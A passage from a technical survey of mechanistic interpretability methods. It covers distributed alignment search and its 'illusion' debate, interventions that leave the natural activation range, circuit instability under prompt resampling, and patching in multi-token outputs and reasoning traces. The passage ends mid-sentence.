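Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives two pairs of items and is meant to output "true" when the items match in both pairs or in neither. They found subspaces for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" with 100% accuracy. They also reached 100% on the entailment task, where their earlier swaps of whole vectors had only partly confirmed the hypothesis.

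But the second perfect score was less informative than it seemed. The subspace for the relation between two words consisted of two smaller representations, one for each word. Swapping it had the same effect as swapping the relation, although the network had not yet computed the relation at that point. The subspaces in the matching task did not split up in this way.

DAS also requires the researcher to choose how many dimensions a variable occupies. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which learns the number of dimensions along with the rotation. The computation needed for the search then grows only with the number of variables, not with the number of variables times the number of dimensions.

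### How a patch can create a pathway

DAS selects only for the output after the patch. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a direction can pass this test even if the model doesn't use it. A successful patch needs a direction that differs between the two inputs and can affect the output. These properties can come from two unrelated directions, a "disconnected" one that varies with the input but has no effect downstream, and a "dormant" one that would affect the output but barely varies.

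Their example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input unchanged:

**h** = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*.

The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Now take *x* = 1 as the base and *x* = 5 as the source, and patch along **v** = (0.707, 0.707, 0), which leaves out the third unit altogether:

**v** · (**h**(source) − **h**) = 0.707 × 4 + 0.707 × 0 = 2.83

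**h**(patched) = (1, 0, 1) + 2.83 × (0.707, 0.707, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

output = 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

Patching the third unit would give the same output. The patch set the second unit, which is 0 on every real input, to half of the difference in the first unit. Fully patching the first unit, the second unit or both would have left the output at 1.

MLP layers have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find a direction for the position of the names in the IOI task, once in the neurons of MLP layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP layer in the task. The table shows the share of the logit difference that each patch removed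 on new sentences. A share above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers patched | Neurons of MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer had a much larger effect than patching the whole layer, and most of that effect vanished when the direction's "disconnected" part, which cannot affect the output, was removed. The residual-stream direction had neither problem. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. In the residual stream, however, the "disconnected" part is only approximately disconnected,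 because it doesn't affect the name movers' queries but other heads may still read it.

The MLP direction generalizes, so testing it on sentences not used in training did not expose the problem. More worryingly, Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where patching along a direction in an MLP layer could make the model give the answer to a different prompt. They also showed that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one such direction. An edit could therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could overwrite facts at layers where tracing had not located them.

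### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think such directions reflect how a network represents information, and see no reason why a genuine representation should avoid dimensions that later weights map to zero.

Their main argument is that the third unit of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the genuine carrier, also seems to fail the test. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

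This result depends on whether the remainder is rescaled. The remainder has a length of 0.45, but the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling it gives (0, 0.894, 0.447), and the patch then gives (1, 1.6, 1.8), with an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the direction look worse, but it makes the direction pass. The misleading direction also passes after rescaling, because the last weights of a network with a single output number respond to only one direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues call its labels artificial, since rotating the hidden units would exchange the roles of the genuine and misleading directions.

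The objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference but changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of sentences, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any structure. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 also removes about half of the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so three components with this effect would together reliably change the answer. The IOI task supports Makelov and colleagues, because the model usually favours the right name by a wide margin, and losing half of that margin is a substantial change.

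For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction on each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may not work for any other pair, and that it confirms only the algorithm "return the source's answer".

The two teams agree on where the model represents the position of the names. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, DAS reached an accuracy of about 11% in the residual stream before layer 8, 48% at the output of that layer's attention, 4% in its MLP neurons, and about 70% in the residual stream after the layer. Attention therefore adds most of the information. No single head in the layer scored above 0%, and the two most important heads together stayed below 20%, so a search over single heads would have missed attention's contribution.

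Makelov and colleagues still disagree with Wu and colleagues about what a successful patch in an MLP layer means. Makelov and colleagues expect every MLP layer between two communicating components to contain directions that can control the output when patched, and think it implausible that all of these layers represent the variable. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as evidence of latent causal structure. A successful patch shows that a direction can control the output, but showing that the model uses the direction takes further evidence, such as which components write to it and which read from it.

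### When activations leave the natural range

Many interventions, including a patch along a disconnected and a dormant direction, put a network in states that natural inputs don't produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains how mixing two natural activations can do this. Suppose the activations for one kind of input fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is about 1.41 from the centre. Among convex shapes, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes rules this out for every pair. For other convex shapes, the paper proves that mixing some pairs gives an activation outside the natural range, but not that mixing a typical pair does.

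Researchers compared natural and altered activations in Llama-based models for three methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. In all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than sets of natural activations differed from each other. The researchers call this divergence common, but they do not estimate how often it occurs across interventions in general.

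A patch that moves activations outside their natural range is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, for example because they depend only on an activation's sign and the patch changes only its magnitude. Whether the patch is harmless also depends on the claim being made, because a change that cancels out in a layer's total output can still mislead someone studying the individual weights.

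The misleading cases involve hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs. In one constructed network, the score is the sum of three ReLU units, and a positive score means class A. Two of the units are active on natural examples of class A, and the third is inactive on all natural examples. Adding the average difference between the classes to two examples of class B changed both to class A, with scores of 0.5 and 0.25. The first score came entirely from the third unit, so that success was misleading. The second came from a unit that is normally active for class A.

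An unnatural activation can also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extension of this network, the patched example stays in class A when a context input is below 0.75 and moves to a third class above that. Normally, the network would not produce that third class when the context input is below 1.

To keep patches closer to natural activations, Grant and colleagues trained Boundless DAS with an added penalty on the distance between the patched activation and the average of natural activations with the same values of the algorithm's variables. A small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. However, a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that the patch avoids hidden pathways, and Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

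### Planted pathways as a test

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, to create cases where the right diagnosis is known. These pathways stay inactive on every test prompt and activate only when a patch pushes the network outside its usual states. Switching them off shows whether a successful patch depended on them. Liu and Chen tested about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, subject–verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she".

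Some pathways pushed individual neurons outside their natural range, while others kept every neuron within its range and only the combination of activations was unusual. The table gives the ROC-AUC for identifying misleading successes among all successful patches, where 0.5 is chance. Each range in the table covers the averages for the different models, tasks and types of pathway.

| Detector | Neurons outside their range | Only the combination unusual |
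|---|---|---|
| Distance from the patched activation to the nearest natural one | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Grant and colleagues' test: add the unnatural part to natural runs and look for a change | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Force later neurons into their natural range and measure the lost effect | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving later activations close to natural ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

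Distance at the patched site was often a worse detector than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking patch change the decision, while a patch that works through the model's own mechanism often has to be larger. Their detector instead measures how much of the decision depends on unusual activity in later layers. Its high scores in the first column partly follow from its design, because restricting neurons to their natural range nearly switches off the planted pathways. The second column is the harder test, and no detector was reliable on it for every model and task.

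The experiment also supports the concern about optimization. When pathways of the first type were present, 81% to 100% of DAS successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on them. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 small to 76%. The team then barred DAS from using the model's main directions of variation and the direction DAS had learned in the unmodified model. DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of pronoun examples, mostly through planted pathways.

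In GPT-2 small, penalizing unusual activity in later layers cut the share of ordinary DAS successes that depended on the planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5% on the pronoun task. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When DAS could not use the main directions, most of the successes that remained under the penalty were still misleading.

These results show what DAS does when an easy shortcut exists, and the researchers had made the shortcuts powerful. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard patches and ordinary DAS depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS often succeeded even without the single largest direction of variation, and none of 2,232 such successes across the three settings tested depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. That fits Wu and colleagues' view that a genuine signal can extend over many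 directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, when the researchers excluded only one or four main directions, about 30% of DAS's successes on subject–verb agreement did depend heavily on out-of-range neurons.

The low figures rule out only hidden pathways that involve individual neurons leaving their usual range. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80% to 94% of misleading successes of this kind, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of activations was unusual.

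### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS looks for variables in linear subspaces, but a network may represent some variables non-linearly. Non-linear maps between activations and variables would cover those cases, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that without any limit on the map, a researcher can match any network to any algorithm.

The proof relies on assumptions they consider fairly weak, including input-injectivity (different inputs produce different hidden activations) and output-surjectivity (each possible output can be produced by some hidden activation). The algorithm must be deterministic and loop-free, and the map must be reversible within each layer. Their formal definition also requires the algorithm and the network to give the same outputs on ordinary inputs, so the result concerns how the network reaches its answers.

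The first two assumptions suggest why the result holds. If each activation identifies its input, a flexible enough map can calculate the algorithm's variables from the activation, even if the network never calculates them. If every output has an activation that produces it, the map can translate the altered variables back into an activation that gives the required output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

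In Pythia language models with random weights, non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the IOI task. They also fit the smallest trained models, which can't do the task. Repeating the original DAS experiments with more powerful maps removed the differences between layers that had seemed to show where the network computed each variable.

Allowing only linear maps blocks this proof, but relies on the assumption that the network represents its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for a better match. Linear maps can also mislead, as Makelov and colleagues showed with a direction in an MLP layer with random weights. Training still made a difference in the Pythia models, where the maps needed for a perfect score on the IOI task became simpler as training progressed.

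## Repeating a localization study with new prompts and other settings

Researchers usually average patching effects over a limited set of prompts. Wang and colleagues used just over 200 prompt pairs to trace the IOI circuit, and a different 200 might have moved a weak head across their cutoff. A circuit is therefore an estimate, and a different sample of prompts or another reasonable analysis of the same sample may give a different circuit.

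Two circuits for the same behaviour can differ because the prompts were too few or because the gradient scores were inaccurate. The model may also contain several circuits that can each produce the behaviour, or it may process the two sets of prompts differently.

### Resampling the prompts

The bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular prompts, without collecting new ones. From a set of *n* prompts, the researcher draws *n* at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some prompts then occur more than once and others not at all. With five prompts, one draw might be 2, 2, 3, 5, 5. The researcher repeats the whole search on each new set and compares the resulting circuits, usually with the Jaccard index:

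*J* = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one.

If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 70, they contain 130 different connections in total, so their Jaccard index is *J* = 70 / 130 = 0.54. To reach 0.8, they would have to share 89. The index also depends on the circuits' relative sizes. A circuit of 50 connections that lies entirely inside one of 100 scores only 0.5, although the two don't conflict.

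In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) ran EAP-IG, the gradient method that averages over mixtures of the two prompts, on 100 bootstrap samples per task. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and the tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement and completing a later year. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new sets from the same prompt generators. They measured circuit error as the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

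| Change to the prompts | Jaccard, all pairs of model and task | Circuit error, all pairs | Jaccard, five shared pairs | Circuit error, five shared pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New sets from the generator | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrase | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

They did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, so only the last two columns, averaged from their detailed results, compare like with like.

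Méloux and colleagues infer that the mechanism is more robust to rewording than to sampling noise, but these figures are weak evidence for that. A new prompt set from the same generator should vary about as much as a bootstrap sample of the same size, yet the circuits found with new sets were far more stable. Their error was also lower in the base Llama model on IOI, at 0.15 with new sets and 0.66 under the bootstrap. Something besides the sampling, such as the number of prompts, may have differed between the conditions.

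The averages also hide large differences. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, every bootstrap sample gave the same circuit, while on the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, the average overlap was 0.33. Many of the Llama circuits had outputs that didn't match the full model's on most prompts, so they were poor explanations regardless of their stability. Some were also so small that changing one connection lowers the overlap considerably. Two circuits with six connections each that differ in one have a Jaccard index of 5 / 7 = 0.71.

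### Variable effects and inaccurate scores

Méloux and colleagues looked for where the instability begins by measuring the exact effect of patching every connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When the effects were estimated with EAP, the plain gradient method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

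Averaging over prompts reduces this variation, because the standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by √*n*. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 prompts give a standard error of 5% of the mean. That is precise for one connection's score, but a search must also use a cutoff to decide which connections to keep. If dozens of them score within 5% of the cutoff, the search will keep a different group with each new sample of prompts.

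Using more prompts does not remove a systematic error in the gradient estimate. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes a correction to EAP-IG called CEAP. EAP-IG treats the activation as if it changed by the same amount at every step between the two prompts. CEAP instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's actual change.

Suppose an activation moves from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and from 1 to 4 in the second, with gradients of 3 and 1. The estimates are

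CEAP: 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6

EAP-IG: 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8.

If the gradient stays constant within each step, the true effect is 6. Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, the exact version of their score ranks the branches by their true effects. The score behind EAP-IG can misrank them.

They tested both methods on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task, found a circuit for each set, and compared the four circuits in pairs. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG and were about as faithful. Overlap alone would be weak evidence of accuracy, since a method that always returned the same circuit would have an overlap of 1. Comparing the methods' scores with the effects of exact patches would test accuracy more directly.

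### When the wording changes the circuit

Wu and colleagues attribute another part of the variation to mixing sentence templates. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts for one task, written in different templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and the year task, and in Pythia-160M.

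A split like this could reflect a real difference in what the model has to do. In some of the agreement templates, the altered noun is the last word before the verb, as in "The keys". In others it comes earlier, as in "The keys next to the cabinets". Attention has to move the noun's number to the final position only in the longer sentence. A circuit averaged over both kinds of template would mix two computations.

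Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can test every template. In one case, they patched a circuit found on one prompt into another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. However, most of their evidence is about overlap between circuits, and low overlap doesn't show that the circuits compute different things.

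Makou and colleagues found that their circuits for common and rare words in a copying task were largely interchangeable, and later found the same pattern for subject–verb agreement in all five of their Pythia models. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Each model was trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorized table after another. In the six models where direct ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, the circuits differed in both their connections and their function.

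Such a transfer test has to restrict the model to the connections the search selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. With so many extra connections, almost any two circuits will seem interchangeable.

### Circuits that no amount of data can separate

When two connections are fully redundant, a search for the smallest faithful circuit can return either one, and testing more prompts will never give a reason to prefer one over the other. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined it by listing every candidate explanation of very small networks. Makou and colleagues reported that several structurally different circuits met the usual criteria.

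Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, because noise can produce the same pattern. In their tests of the instruction-tuned Llama on the year task, the most typical of seven circuits had 28 connections. When they combined the scores by median instead of by sum and took replacement values from corrupted prompts instead of averages, they found a circuit with 10. The two circuits shared three connections, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. Both disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so circuit error was no reason to prefer either one.

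In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues proposed formal hypothesis tests for whether a given circuit is sufficient, necessary and minimal. Makou and colleagues report that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. But these tests evaluate a fixed circuit. Two different circuits could both pass, and passing doesn't show whether a new sample would lead to the same circuit.

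### Varying every defensible setting

Mahale (2026) asked in *Explanation Multiplicity* whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would reach the same conclusion. The study was motivated by the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small while varying seven choices, including the scoring method, the replacement value, the metric and the sampled prompts. Every option came from a published implementation.

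Of the grid's 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04. A fixed rule was then used to describe each circuit by its size and by whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers. In the two most common descriptions, the behaviour was in early layers (41.1% of circuits) and in late layers (28.5%).

| Circuits compared | Pairs with different statements |
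|---|---|
| All | 73.2% |
| Found with the same metric | 59.4% |
| Of the same size | 27.5% |
| Random, of the same size | 42.3% |

Size accounts for much of the disagreement, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections and the statement includes size. But when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs still differed in their layers. Fixing the random seed, which determined the sampled prompts, made almost no difference, so the analyst's settings mattered far more than the sample for a statement this coarse.

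The circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, so they contain information about the model. The study covers only one model and one task, and Mahale has planned but not yet run a replication in Pythia-160M. More than half of the surviving circuits came from a single metric that rejected almost nothing. A third had just 10 connections, and circuits of that size were right on only about half of the prompts, so disagreement among them is less worrying than disagreement among circuits that perform the task well.

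Mahale also found that the circuits answered different prompts correctly. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.015, where 1 is perfect. Mahale takes this as evidence against the view that searches return interchangeable circuits. But the comparison requires testing both circuits on the same prompts, and the seed changed which prompts the study used. Both results could still be right, because Makou and colleagues kept one search method and changed the words, whereas Mahale changed the metric and the replacement value, which affects what the search measures.

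### Stable circuits that are not specific to a task

A circuit can reappear in every sample because it contains components the model needs for any task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for this with six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers kept the 10% of components with the highest EAP-IG scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its prompts. They then ablated each task's circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks.

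| Measure | Heads and MLP layers | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a single prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP layers were consistent across prompts but not specific to their task, because removing another task's circuit hurt performance nearly as much as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were task-specific but hardly consistent across prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. These layers may do general work that any answer requires.

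Both levels had exceptions. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged. Ablating the heads and MLP layers that the addition circuit did not share with another task's circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

Changing the attribution method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP layers for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Circuits found for the same task with EAP-IG and another attribution method had an index of only 0.23.

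### Keeping only what survives resampling

If repeated searches return different circuits, a researcher can keep the connections that most of the circuits share. *CIRCUS* (2026) scores each connection by the share of pruning settings that retain it. A score of 1 means that every setting tried retained the connection, though other settings might not.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this kind of vote into a guarantee. Their method works with any search algorithm:

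1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability *p*, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search selects each component.
3. Include a component if its selection probability is above a threshold τ, allowing for the error in estimating it from 1,000 runs. Exclude it if the probability of leaving it out is above τ.
4. Treat every other component as undecided and leave it out of the circuit.

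With 99.9% confidence, the decisions on components that were not undecided stay the same after any *r* additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down.

The main image experiments used *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives 1.17. This rounds down to *r* = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to only one image. Reaching *r* = 59 with the same τ would require deleting 99% of the examples in every run, which is workable only with a large dataset.

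In an image classifier, certified circuits identified their class in 95% of ordinary test images using 34% of the components, while uncertified circuits reached 83% using 70%. These accuracy figures should be read with caution because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that gave the same answer for every image could score 100%. That may help explain why certified circuits reached 94% on a set of difficult photographs where the full model reached 7%.

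The method also worked in GPT-2 small. On IOI, a harder version of IOI and the year task, certified circuits matched the accuracy of EAP-IG circuits with 58%, 38% and 75% fewer connections. But Anani and colleagues compared circuits rediscovered on a different kind of data only for image models. In those models, the certified circuits usually overlapped more.

Voting can leave out interchangeable connections. If a search picks each of two equivalent connections half the time, neither passes the threshold, and the certified circuit omits both. The guarantee also doesn't extend to other settings, and a search with a consistent error will produce the same wrong circuit every time.

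### Finding the source of a disagreement

Each source of disagreement predicts a different result when the researcher repeats part of the study.

| Source | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few prompts | Repeat the search on larger sets | Overlap rises with the number of prompts |
| Inaccurate gradient scores | Patch the disputed connections exactly, on the same prompts | The measured effects differ from the estimates |
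| Several valid circuits | Run each circuit on the other's prompts | Both work about equally well on both sets |
| Different processing of the prompts | Run each circuit on the other's prompts | Each works clearly better on its own set |

In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), an example of the first test, circuits in vision transformers became steadily more stable as the number of images grew. If the overlap between circuits instead levels off at a low value, sampling error can't fully explain it.

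Researchers comparing circuits on individual prompts should look at raw differences as well as normalized scores. Wu and colleagues found that the most extreme normalized scores usually came from prompts where the full model's output barely changes between the corrupted and clean versions.

### What a study should report

Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap results meets that standard. Resampling need not take much computing time if the researcher saves the scores for each prompt. Anani and colleagues' 1,000 runs took only about 2.4 times the computing time of a single search.

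Together, these studies suggest reporting:

- the number of prompts, the templates and how the researcher made the corrupted versions
- the average overlap and the spread of the circuit error across bootstrap samples, along with the size of the circuits
- how often each connection appears, so that readers can distinguish a stable core from marginal connections
- exact patching results for the connections that matter most to the conclusion
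- the circuit's performance on templates that the search did not use
- the damage from ablating the circuit, compared with ablating another task's circuit and a random one of the same size
- the other defensible settings tried, how many of them produced no circuit, and what share led to the same conclusion.

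## Patching in generated text and reasoning traces

Almost every experiment so far scored a single token, such as "Mary" or "Paris", but this method doesn't work for longer answers. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "the heart of Paris", and a patch changes this to "the centre of Rome". Both answers start with "the", so a score for the first token may show no effect. After the second word, the two runs have different preceding text, so a later difference could come from the patch or from the words already written. Positions also stop matching, since "Paris" might be the fourth word of one answer and the ninth of another. And "the French capital" is as correct as "Paris", so no single logit can measure whether the answer is right.

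Researchers either fix the text in advance and score it, or let the patched model write freely and judge the result.

### Scoring a whole answer

The easiest case is an answer of several tokens with only one acceptable form. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, studied how two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, read the value of a bar in a chart. The prompt asks for an integer and nothing else. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, 20 and 25 begin with the same token, so the researchers scored the complete answer. They used teacher forcing: they fed the model a fixed answer one token at a time, whatever it would have written itself, and added up the log probabilities,

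S(*a*) = log P(*a*₁) + log P(*a*₂ given *a*₁) + …

Each chart has a counterfactual version, for example with the bar one tick higher. If *a* is the right answer for the original chart and *a*′ the right answer for the counterfactual one, then in any run

margin = S(*a*) − S(*a*′)

R = (patched margin − counterfactual margin) / (original margin − counterfactual margin).

This is the usual normalized score with summed log probabilities in place of logits. In an invented example, the original answer is 25 and the counterfactual answer is 20. The first digit contributes equally to both sums and cancels out. After the "2", the original run gives "5" a probability of 0.98 and "0" a probability of 0.01, a margin of log 98 = 4.58. The counterfactual run has the reverse, −4.58. If the patched run gives 0.8 and 0.1, its margin is log 8 = 2.08, and

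R = (2.08 + 4.58) / (4.58 + 4.58) = 0.73.

Longer answers tend to have lower sums, but a fixed penalty for length appears in all three margins and cancels. If one answer is the beginning of the other, as with 2 and 25, the score should also include the token that ends the answer, because otherwise the shorter answer can never score lower than the longer one.

Niu and colleagues used this score to measure the effect of patching the image tokens that cover a bar whose height had changed. Patching the tokens around the changed top gave an R of 0.78 in Qwen and 0.94 in InternVL. Patching those on the unchanged body gave 0.33 and 0.49, although more tokens cover the body.

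A margin compares only two answers, so R can be high even if the patched model would write a third. The researchers therefore also scored four candidate answers. For a bar worth 20, they took the bar's states from a chart where it was one tick higher (25) and the axis states from a chart with doubled numbers (40). They put both into the original run. If the model combines them, the answer should be 50. The combined answer scored higher than the other three in 99.6% of cases in InternVL and 90.8% in Qwen. The researchers used only charts that both models read correctly without a patch, so the results don't cover how misreadings arise.

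### Patching the model's own response

If there is no obvious wrong answer to compare with, a researcher can measure how far a patch moves the model's predictions at every token. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, describes two ways of doing this with KL divergence. For an answer of two tokens they are

per token: KL at token 1 + KL at token 2 after the correct token 1

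whole sequence: KL at token 1 + average KL at token 2 over the first tokens the unpatched model might write.

Researchers can measure a patch's effect on an answer of several tokens in two ways. One compares the model's next-token predictions with and without the patch at each position in a reference answer. This is easy to compute, but it shows only how the patch affects the model when the answer so far matches the reference. The other measures the change in the distribution over complete answers, but the number of possible beginnings grows so fast with length that long answers need an approximation.

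The per-token version needs an expected answer, which open text doesn't have. Sun therefore proposes clean-to-clean patching, which uses the model's own response as the reference:

1. Sample a response to the prompt.
2. Run the model on the prompt followed by padding tokens, so that the text is as long as it would be with the response, and save the activations.
3. Run the model on the text that includes the response, and patch in activations from the padded run.
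4. Measure how much worse the model now predicts its own response.

The padded text is as long as the original, so positions match. Patching in the noising direction finds components that the model needs to reproduce what it wrote. These include components that only handle grammar, because the padded run lacks the whole response, not just the part that determines the answer. Padding is also unlike any ordinary continuation, so it may produce unnatural activations.

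The paper applied this to statements about sport, such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown", which Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had to judge as plausible or not. It divided the statements into five random groups and used EAP-IG to estimate the importance of every connection in each model, separately for each group. The five rankings agreed more closely when the models reasoned in writing before answering. Sun takes this as preliminary evidence that written reasoning leads a model to reuse the same components. However, each score is computed from more tokens when the response is longer, which alone could make the rankings agree more closely.

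### Patching the prompt and checking the output with a program

Some instructions allow many correct responses but are easy to check, such as "use no commas" or "write at least 300 words". Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, studied 541 prompts with such constraints in Qwen3 models, which can answer directly or write a reasoning trace first. Depending on its size, a model satisfied 10% to 20% of the prompts in one mode but not the other. The models did better with reasoning on constraints that need planning across the whole response, such as word counts, but worse on those that depend on exact form, such as avoiding commas.

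The patching experiment covered 215 cases in which a model satisfied a constraint in only one mode, drawn from four models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The output of one attention or MLP layer was saved while the model processed the prompt in the successful mode, then copied into the same stage of the failing mode. The model then wrote a complete response, and a program checked whether it met the constraint. The patch was active only while the model read the prompt, because leaving it on would have overwritten the activations of every newly generated token with prompt activations.

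Of the exact-form cases, 52% were restored by at least one patch, compared with only 31% of the planning cases. Senthil Kumar suggests that the benefit for planning arises partly while the model writes its trace, where a patch to the prompt can't reach it.

Rounding differences could explain these results. The direct-answer prompt is the reasoning prompt with an empty reasoning block added at the end. No position in these models can draw on later ones, so activations at the shared positions, where the experiment patched, should already be identical in both modes apart from rounding. The patch's location also seems to have hardly mattered. Attention and MLP patches had almost the same success rates, and in cases that at least one patch restored, about 77% of all patches did. Tiny rounding differences can redirect a long response, so repeating a failed run may sometimes produce a pass. Copying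 a failing run's activations into itself would show how often, but the paper reports no such control. Without it, the gap between 52% and 31% is little evidence of what the prompt activations contain.

### Moving a reasoning state into a direct answer

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, patched activations from a reasoning trace into a run without one, using 1,319 arithmetic word problems. When prompted for step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought), Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems and Qwen 2.5 7B solved 89.2%. When prompted for only the number, the models solved 8.7% and 19.8%, respectively.

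The researchers saved the residual stream at every token of a trace. They copied one of these vectors over the last prompt position of the direct-answer run, at the same layer, and let the model continue. This avoids having to match positions, because every vector goes to the same place. They tried every token in about half of the layers and counted a patch as successful if the last number in the output was correct.

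For 99.5% of the problems in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen, at least one patch succeeded. This figure is much less impressive than it sounds. A trace of 150 tokens allows 2,400 patches over 16 layers. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be

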